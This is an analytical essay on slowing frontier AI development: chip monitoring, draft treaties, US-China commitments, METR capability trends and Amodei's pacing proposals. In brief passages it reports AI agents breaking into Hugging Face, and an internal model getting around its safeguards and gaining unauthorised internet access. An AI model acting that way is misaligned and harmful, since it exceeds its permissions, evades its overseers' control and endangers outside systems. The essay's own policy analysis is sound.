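Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only company making the most advanced machines for printing them. Although China is developing its own supply chain, inspectors could still watch a fairly small number of factories and follow each new chip to the data centre that installs it.

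They would also have to find the chips that companies have already sold. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Smaller sites are harder to find partly because they use less power. At the rate given earlier for the world's AI chips, 100,000 H100s draw about 67 megawatts and 1,000 draw less than one megawatt.

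Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the owners are doing with them. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so inspectors could prevent training at a site by allowing only slow cables. They could also install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and heat, and repeat some of the declared work to check the results. Chips that securely reported their own use would reduce the need for visits, but Scher and colleagues think these could take another two to five years to develop.

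Better algorithms are much harder to detect, because a small team can develop them on ordinary-looking equipment. The computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued, a treaty that allowed private clusters of 16 chips would have to lower its limit to less than one chip within three years to give the same protection. Progress can also jump suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, equal to two years of ordinary progress.

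One of Carlsmith's biggest doubts about international restraint is that secret work on algorithms would be hard to detect. American officials might be confident that China was building no new data centres and still not know whether it had a secret team working on algorithms. Limits on chips would slow such a team down, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. But he thinks a surveillance system that could rule out every secret project would be frightening in itself.

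### MIRI's draft agreement

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues' draft, published in November 2025, gives detailed rules for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main limits are on the number of calculations in a training run.

| Activity | Rule |
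|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations | Banned |
| Training with 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> calculations | Needs approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only listed methods |
| Training with fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> calculations | Allowed without approval |
| Giving an existing model more than 10<sup>23</sup> calculations of further training | Banned |
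| Keeping a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> calculations and about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore train small models, but training a banned one would be impractical. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took three times as much computation to train as the draft allows. People could keep using such models, but training a new one on that scale would require an exemption.

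Countries would have 120 days to register their larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. They would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, but allow work on particular uses such as medical diagnosis. To enforce the research ban, inspectors would interview people in the field, and member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

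The rule for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites, has one weakness. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after a council initially made up of the United States and China had unanimously approved the inspection. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The other would have to rely on its satellites, spies and informants, and on the draft's permission to act against a violator.

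The draft has also become outdated quickly. It focuses on training because it was not obvious that the models of August 2025 could do much to advance superintelligence themselves. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could automate a substantial part of AI research, governments would also have to control how people run them, which would require more intrusive monitoring. Anthropic estimates that Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's AI development work, so that warning may already apply. If governments froze training now, companies would still have models that could search for better algorithms.

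Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement, and suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages.

### A treaty that worked and one that a signatory secretly broke

The START I treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, is an encouraging precedent. It limited each side to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads, so each had to phase out more than 4,000. The two governments didn't trust each other, but each could check what the other was doing. They told each other where their strategic weapons were, shared almost all the flight data from their missile tests, and promised not to interfere with each other's means of surveillance, such as satellites. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years.

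The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded the weapons programme it had promised to give up. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from scientists who defected, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence only in 1992.

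Governments can count missiles because they are large, but a laboratory that grows germs for weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. Big data centres are closer to missiles in this respect, and research on algorithms is closer to germ laboratories, so an AI treaty could work well for chips but badly for research. The Soviet case also supports the draft's emphasis on whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to reveal a secret research programme.

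Detecting a violation is not enough to stop it. North Korea belonged to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which provides for inspections. Acting on intelligence from other countries, the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection of North Korea's undeclared plutonium production. North Korea refused, later left the treaty, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

### What governments have promised

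Actual cooperation between the United States and China is at a much earlier stage. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Suspicion remained strong, and Asia Times reported before their September summit that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage.

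At the summit, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due in November, and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are nearly identical, but the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI".

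If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call over such a channel could prevent retaliation. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither commitment limits what either country may build.

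The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this would work. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) adds that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. For now, it is closer to a statement than a commitment. The word "involved" is also broad, since it covers an officer who approves whatever the machine recommends.

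Leaders made many more statements at the United Nations in September. Aguirre (2026) describes them in *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on advanced AI. Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, together with Amodei and Delangue, asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

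A declaration doesn't oblige Finland or Norway to do anything about a model trained in Texas. Aguirre, the institute's president, wants countries to go further by licensing AI companies and keeping any that fail basic safety requirements out of their markets. This would give countries without leading AI companies some influence, if enough of them acted together to make the lost sales matter.

### What companies have promised, and whether they may agree

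Companies in the United States have made more specific, though voluntary, commitments. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

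These promises are more useful than a general call for caution because people will be able to check whether the companies have met the deadlines. Auditors might also give each company a reason to believe that its rivals are taking precautions. But hiring an auditor doesn't limit how capable a company's models may be, and the companies haven't promised to let auditors stop a project.

If the companies tried to agree on limits themselves, they could violate antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer customers. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' public support for slower development amounts to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers may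 find this hard to prove, because executives can say similar things in public without having agreed to anything. The suit could still discourage the private conversations that a real agreement would need.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The experts' caution is understandable because companies could use safety as an excuse to keep prices high or shut out smaller rivals.

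The government could avoid most of this difficulty by setting the limits itself, since companies that obey the same law don't need a deal with each other. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this approach within one country. A regulator could examine a company's safety case, keep its technical secrets from competitors, and decide whether the company may go on to its next model, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft.

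### Whether agreements would favour cheats

An agreement could leave honest countries worse off if others broke it in secret. Carlsmith estimates that if the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps halving every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. A project with a hundredth would need about four and a half years.

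Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because fewer people would be working on them with fewer chips for experiments, although automated research could speed up progress again. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building a system capable of ending the world. It could prolong that period by tightening the limits on chips as algorithms improved. He is much more doubtful about pauses lasting decades.

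Carlsmith also suggests building approved data centres where other countries could destroy them if the agreement broke down. Scher and colleagues' draft allows cyberattacks and military strikes on illegal projects as a last resort, after measures such as sanctions have failed. These threats might deter cheating, but carrying one out against a nuclear power could start the kind of war that people hope AI agreements will help prevent. Destroying a data centre would also not destroy an algorithm that its owners had copied elsewhere.

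### Whether agreements would concentrate power

The race model implies that fewer teams are better, and the simplest way to reduce their number is to merge them. But a single international project that succeeded would have no rival to check its power, and whoever controlled it could dominate everyone else. This is Carlsmith's main worry about restraint, along with the possibility that one country would use AI-powered military superiority to impose limits on the others.

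He sees strong pressure in this direction because countries have no neutral regulator above them. An international body that approved new models would have to examine their designs. If some of its staff were Chinese, American officials would expect the designs to reach Beijing, where they could help a secret project. Chinese officials would have the same fear about Washington. Countries could avoid the problem by sharing everything, but the leading country would give up its advantage. They could also approve nothing new, as MIRI's draft largely proposes, but they would miss out on the benefits of better systems.

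Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous. Without an agreement, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, which would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. A halt would prevent that because nobody would have superintelligence. They also propose narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. Carlsmith adds that agreements could expire unless governments renewed them.

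The reply is convincing about superintelligence, since stopping a dangerous machine gives a regulator much less power than owning one would. It is less convincing about the powers that governments would need to enforce the halt. The draft would let them track researchers and ban some publications, possibly for decades, and would give the United States and China a veto over medium-sized training runs in every other member country.

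Agreements could also shift power between countries. If democracies are ahead, a pause gives authoritarian governments time to catch up, and Carlsmith thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this. A perfect freeze would preserve the lead, but in practice the country behind could gain from leaked designs or from breaking the rules. How much power a democracy should be willing to lose depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. In Carlsmith's example, a government that valued its rival's world order half as much as its own would prefer to let the rival build superintelligence alone, at a 60% risk of extinction, only if its own attempt had more than an 80% chance of killing everyone.

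## Slow development: what time would buy and what it would cost

Slowing down has drawbacks even if every rival agrees to it, so it makes sense only if people can use the time. How much a delay helps depends on how fast AI is improving, and the most widely used measure of that comes from METR.

### How fast AI is improving

METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long skilled people took to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. Between 2019 and 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026), and in March 2025 the longest was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks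 with checkable answers.

The rate of growth is more certain than the time horizon itself. Few people will spend days on a test task, so METR often has to estimate how long a person would need. In January it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much this uncertainty affects METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the newest figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

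Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, for AI, a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult than a 2-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The doublings of the past two years were in the harder range.

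Even specialists have trouble predicting the pace. In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought this was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a plausible range from 5 to 66 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). November's figure of 27 hours is close to her January forecast, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the November figure comes from a harder set of tasks.

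Research also involves judgment, which is hard to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can automatically reward a model for correct answers, and warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

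Horizons are much shorter on the work that AI companies do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's figure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and finds that those extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is right that nobody should read METR's figure as the length of job an agent can do in an office. But OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so agents are improving quickly on this work too.

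### How much AI speeds up AI research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer wrote eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In its October securities filing, Anthropic reported a third-quarter figure of more than 45 times the 2024 level, though the two sources may count code differently. It also reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

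Progress has sped up much less than code output has grown. METR examined Anthropic in October and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI had probably caused most of the increase, but it had no decisive evidence, according to *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026). Besides code, research requires chips for experiments and someone to decide which experiments to run. Still, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

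Forecasters draw very different conclusions from this evidence. In November the AI Futures Project said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Later that month, in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would lead to AI better than any human expert.

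Three months is a large part of the time left if the AI Futures Project is right, but hardly matters if Erdil's median is right. But even Erdil puts the chance that the dangerous period begins within about two years at one in five, and laws and inspections can take longer than that to set up.

### Why self-improvement leaves less time for correction

Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to develop and its developers need 4 months to find and fix a serious flaw, which leaves them 8 months to spare. If each generation then doubles the speed of research, the next ones take 6 months, 3 months and 6 weeks. Once development takes 3 months and a fix still takes 4, a successor is ready before developers have fixed the flaw in the model that helped build it.

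Four months isn't an unusually long time to deal with a problem. OpenAI took about two months to connect its first warning signs with the attack on Hugging Face.

AI can speed up safety research as well. If it sped up every part of the work equally, developers would keep the same safety margin. But people still have to read the evidence, argue about what it means and decide whether to continue, and outside reviewers and legislators take even longer. Training a model ties up many chips for weeks or months, which limits how short the time between generations can get, but that may still not give people enough time.

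Amodei said in November that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might soon be able to, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Several recent proposals aim to slow development before that happens.

### What the proposals would stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, but no leading company paused. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Such a ban would not cover ordinary AI products, but someone would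 have to decide when work on a better product had become work on superintelligence.

Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to ban superintelligent AI now, without waiting for another warning shot. With an early ban, nobody needs to know exactly where the danger begins. But the ban would need inspections and enforcement that no group of countries has yet agreed to.

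In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI development. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Carlsmith calls developing such tools in advance "building the brakes". The idea appeals to people who disagree about the danger, since someone who doubts that a slowdown will be necessary can still want the option.

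In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and said that companies must slow down. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, then having democratic countries coordinate limits, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, turned this into an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises its five parts:

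- Companies would assess the risks whenever a leading model started training or internal use, as well as at release.
- Government or licensed testers could block both training and release.
- Outside evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

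Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. It has also postponed the start of its next model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, from November until at least January.

| Proposal | What it would stop | For how long | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Developers, or governments if they refused |
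| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Until it has scientific and public support | Scientists and the public |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | No set time | US government, working with others |
| Amodei's legal wait, November 2026 | Using a much stronger model to improve the next | 60 to 90 days | Legislators |
| Anthropic's own wait | The same, for its own models | 14 days | Anthropic |
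| Anthropic's training delay | Pre-training its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic |

According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, suggested limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and these limits could change over time. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Amodei says no such incident prompted Anthropic's delay.

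### How much 90 days would slow progress

At METR's rate, 90 days is about 0.82 of a doubling, so a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 48 hours (27 × 2<sup>0.82</sup>).

A 90-day wait would prevent at most part of that growth, because it would only keep one new model out of research on making future models more capable. The company's staff would continue that research with older models, and they could also train new models and install more chips. Other companies could do the same.

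METR's older trend gives a rough upper limit on the effect. If the wait removed all the recent acceleration, the doubling time would return to seven months and the horizon would reach about 36 hours after 90 days. Older models would still be helping, so the real figure would probably be between 36 and 48 hours. The company would lose at most about six weeks of progress at today's speed.

The effect also depends on how often new models appear. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If better models kept arriving at that rate, a 90-day wait would mean that capability research always used a model at least one generation old. With a 14-day wait, researchers could use the newest model about 80% of the time.

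Two weeks therefore does little to slow a company down, and Amodei describes it as a first step. Its main use is to give evaluators a chance to find out whether a model is misaligned before it starts work on its successor, when it could pass on the flaw. The evaluators would need to work quickly, and Anthropic would need to act on what they found.

The exemption for safety work could become a loophole. It lets Anthropic use a new model for safety and security research from the first day, which makes sense because the delay is meant to give that research time. But a method that makes agents follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful, so the company will have to decide whether work on such a method counts as safety research.

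### What people would do with the time

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build AI. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which convinced him that a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

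He thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or hacking. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, so researchers can learn how such behaviour arises and how to prevent it. He believes this research could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown delayed critically capable models by even a year or two.

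This argument is convincing for laboratory work. The investigators of the AISI incident could replay an agent's decisions and change one fact at a time. Doing this with a model that could not have carried out the attack would have taught them little. A pause in 2023 would also have ended long before models like today's existed, and researchers would have met the same problems later with no more time to study them.

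This argument is less convincing for the other things that slowing down requires. Governments could have started tracking chips, training inspectors and negotiating agreements without a dangerous model to study. If work on chips that securely report their own use had begun in 2023, it might be nearly finished by now. Instead, as the employees' letter of July 2026 notes, the world still lacks the tools to pace development deliberately.

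Somebody could also use Amodei's reasoning to put off slowing down year after year, because each year's models will be more informative than the last. Waiting for better evidence is sensible only while the models that provide it are still safe to study.

Anthropic has already used some of its extra time to move dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and it is moving over 100 more. The staff already moved have found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were, but the systems do seem to have needed the work. Anthropic has also restricted access to the computers that hold its most sensitive models, and says it will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

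AI may be able to use the time better than people can. Noahpinion describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% over five to seven days, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time. If results like this hold for harder problems, AI with enough computers could do years of human work in a few months. Carlsmith argues that the amount of time still matters, because even automated researchers will have too little if a company moves on to the next model immediately.

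### Delayed medicine

The most obvious drawback of slowing down is that sick people might have to wait longer for cures. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, weighed economic growth against the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and people can stop using it at any time. Jones values a year of life at about six times a person's annual consumption. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as that multiple is below the growth rate divided by the extinction risk, which in this example is 10% divided by 1%, or 10.

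The multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. How fast it rises depends on how quickly money loses its value to them. If doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount of wellbeing, people should use AI for 40 years, becoming about 55 times as rich with a 33% chance of dying out along the way. If money loses its value faster, at a rate economists also consider realistic, they should stop after about four and a half years, having accepted a risk of just over 4%. If the risk were 2% a year, the ratio would be 5 and they should never start.

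Longer lives would raise the risk people would accept from AI more than higher incomes would. Jones finds that people would accept much larger risks if AI also greatly reduced ordinary deaths, since death from cancer and death in a catastrophe are equally final for the person who dies.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. If superintelligence raised average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, people who wanted to live as long as possible should prefer building it to never building it, even with up to a 97% chance of catastrophe, because a 3% chance of 1,400 more years gives an expected 42 years.

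But hardly anyone who favours pacing wants to give up on AI forever, and the calculation is very different for a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would save more existing people than would die because of it if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. For a 90-day delay, the threshold is about 0.2 points.

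Bostrom finds that the best course is often to move quickly until the technology is nearly ready and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, which is fairly close to Amodei's position. Counting future generations makes the case for patience far stronger. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

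Pacing AI development would also delay medical advances by less than the length of the wait, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, and clinical trials take years no matter how capable the model used to propose the drug. A long prohibition would do much more harm, and people who died during it could not be compensated later.

### Less cautious rivals

A company or country that slows down may hand the lead to one that takes fewer precautions. Amodei notes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A six-week delay could use up a large part of such a lead. He rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also wants tighter controls on exports to China while American companies slow down.

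*How to pace the US frontier* replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, AI Futures Project, 2026). Chinese companies improve their models partly by training them on the answers of American models, a method called distillation, and may steal American algorithms. If American models were less capable, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

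This reply holds only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American progress. Suppose China instead progressed independently at today's American speed, while a series of 90-day waits cut American progress to about half that speed, the largest effect calculated above. A six-month American lead would then last about a year, and a twelve-month lead about two years. It therefore looks as if the United States could slow down temporarily without losing its lead, but could do so permanently only if China slowed down too.

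Carlsmith adds that people who oppose all restraint, but accept that survival might sometimes require it, are in effect planning to die in those cases. He also thinks supporters of restraint should be prepared to reject a particular slowdown if it would give too much power to an authoritarian government.

### A sudden jump afterwards

A pause could also store up progress for later. Suppose governments stopped large training runs for two years while factories kept making chips. If the number of chips doubled each year and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, developers could train with the equivalent of 36 times as much computation on the day the ban ended. They would make in one step the progress that might otherwise have been spread over several generations of models. AI researchers call this capacity an overhang.

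After such a jump, AI would probably be no more capable than it would have been without the pause, and researchers would have had two extra years to prepare. But they would miss the intermediate models that Amodei wants them to study. Society would also have less time to adapt to each improvement, which is Carlsmith's concern.

Governments could reduce the overhang by also limiting chip production and research on algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose, or by gradually raising the permitted size of training runs. Waiting periods mostly avoid the problem, because companies keep training and releasing models in the meantime, and fourteen days of unused capacity is too little to cause much of a jump.

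### Whose interests a slowdown serves

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes its own rules to its advantage. A leading company can benefit from a rule that slows everyone, because it keeps its lead and can afford lawyers and auditors that a new competitor can't.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his September proposals all benefited Anthropic. The company was leading the race, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay its sale of shares to the public. When Anthropic had earlier suggested a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine and believed Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

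Karpf is most persuasive about the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. A company that invites evaluators can ask them to leave. The evaluators may also hope to work there one day, since Anthropic advertises even entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

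The November plan answers part of this criticism. It would make evaluators compulsory and let the government or licensed testers block training. Amodei also says that a federal law should let states set stricter rules in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. An industry trying to write itself a lenient law would be unlikely to ask for these provisions. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so the burden would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals rather than on small competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about the states and lawsuits, but considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

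Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone, but Anthropic chose 14, which suggests how long a company will wait when its rivals don't have to. The 14-day wait is voluntary, and Amodei describes it as an experiment. He has suggested that Anthropic may lengthen it, but without a law the company could also drop it as soon as a competitor pulled ahead.
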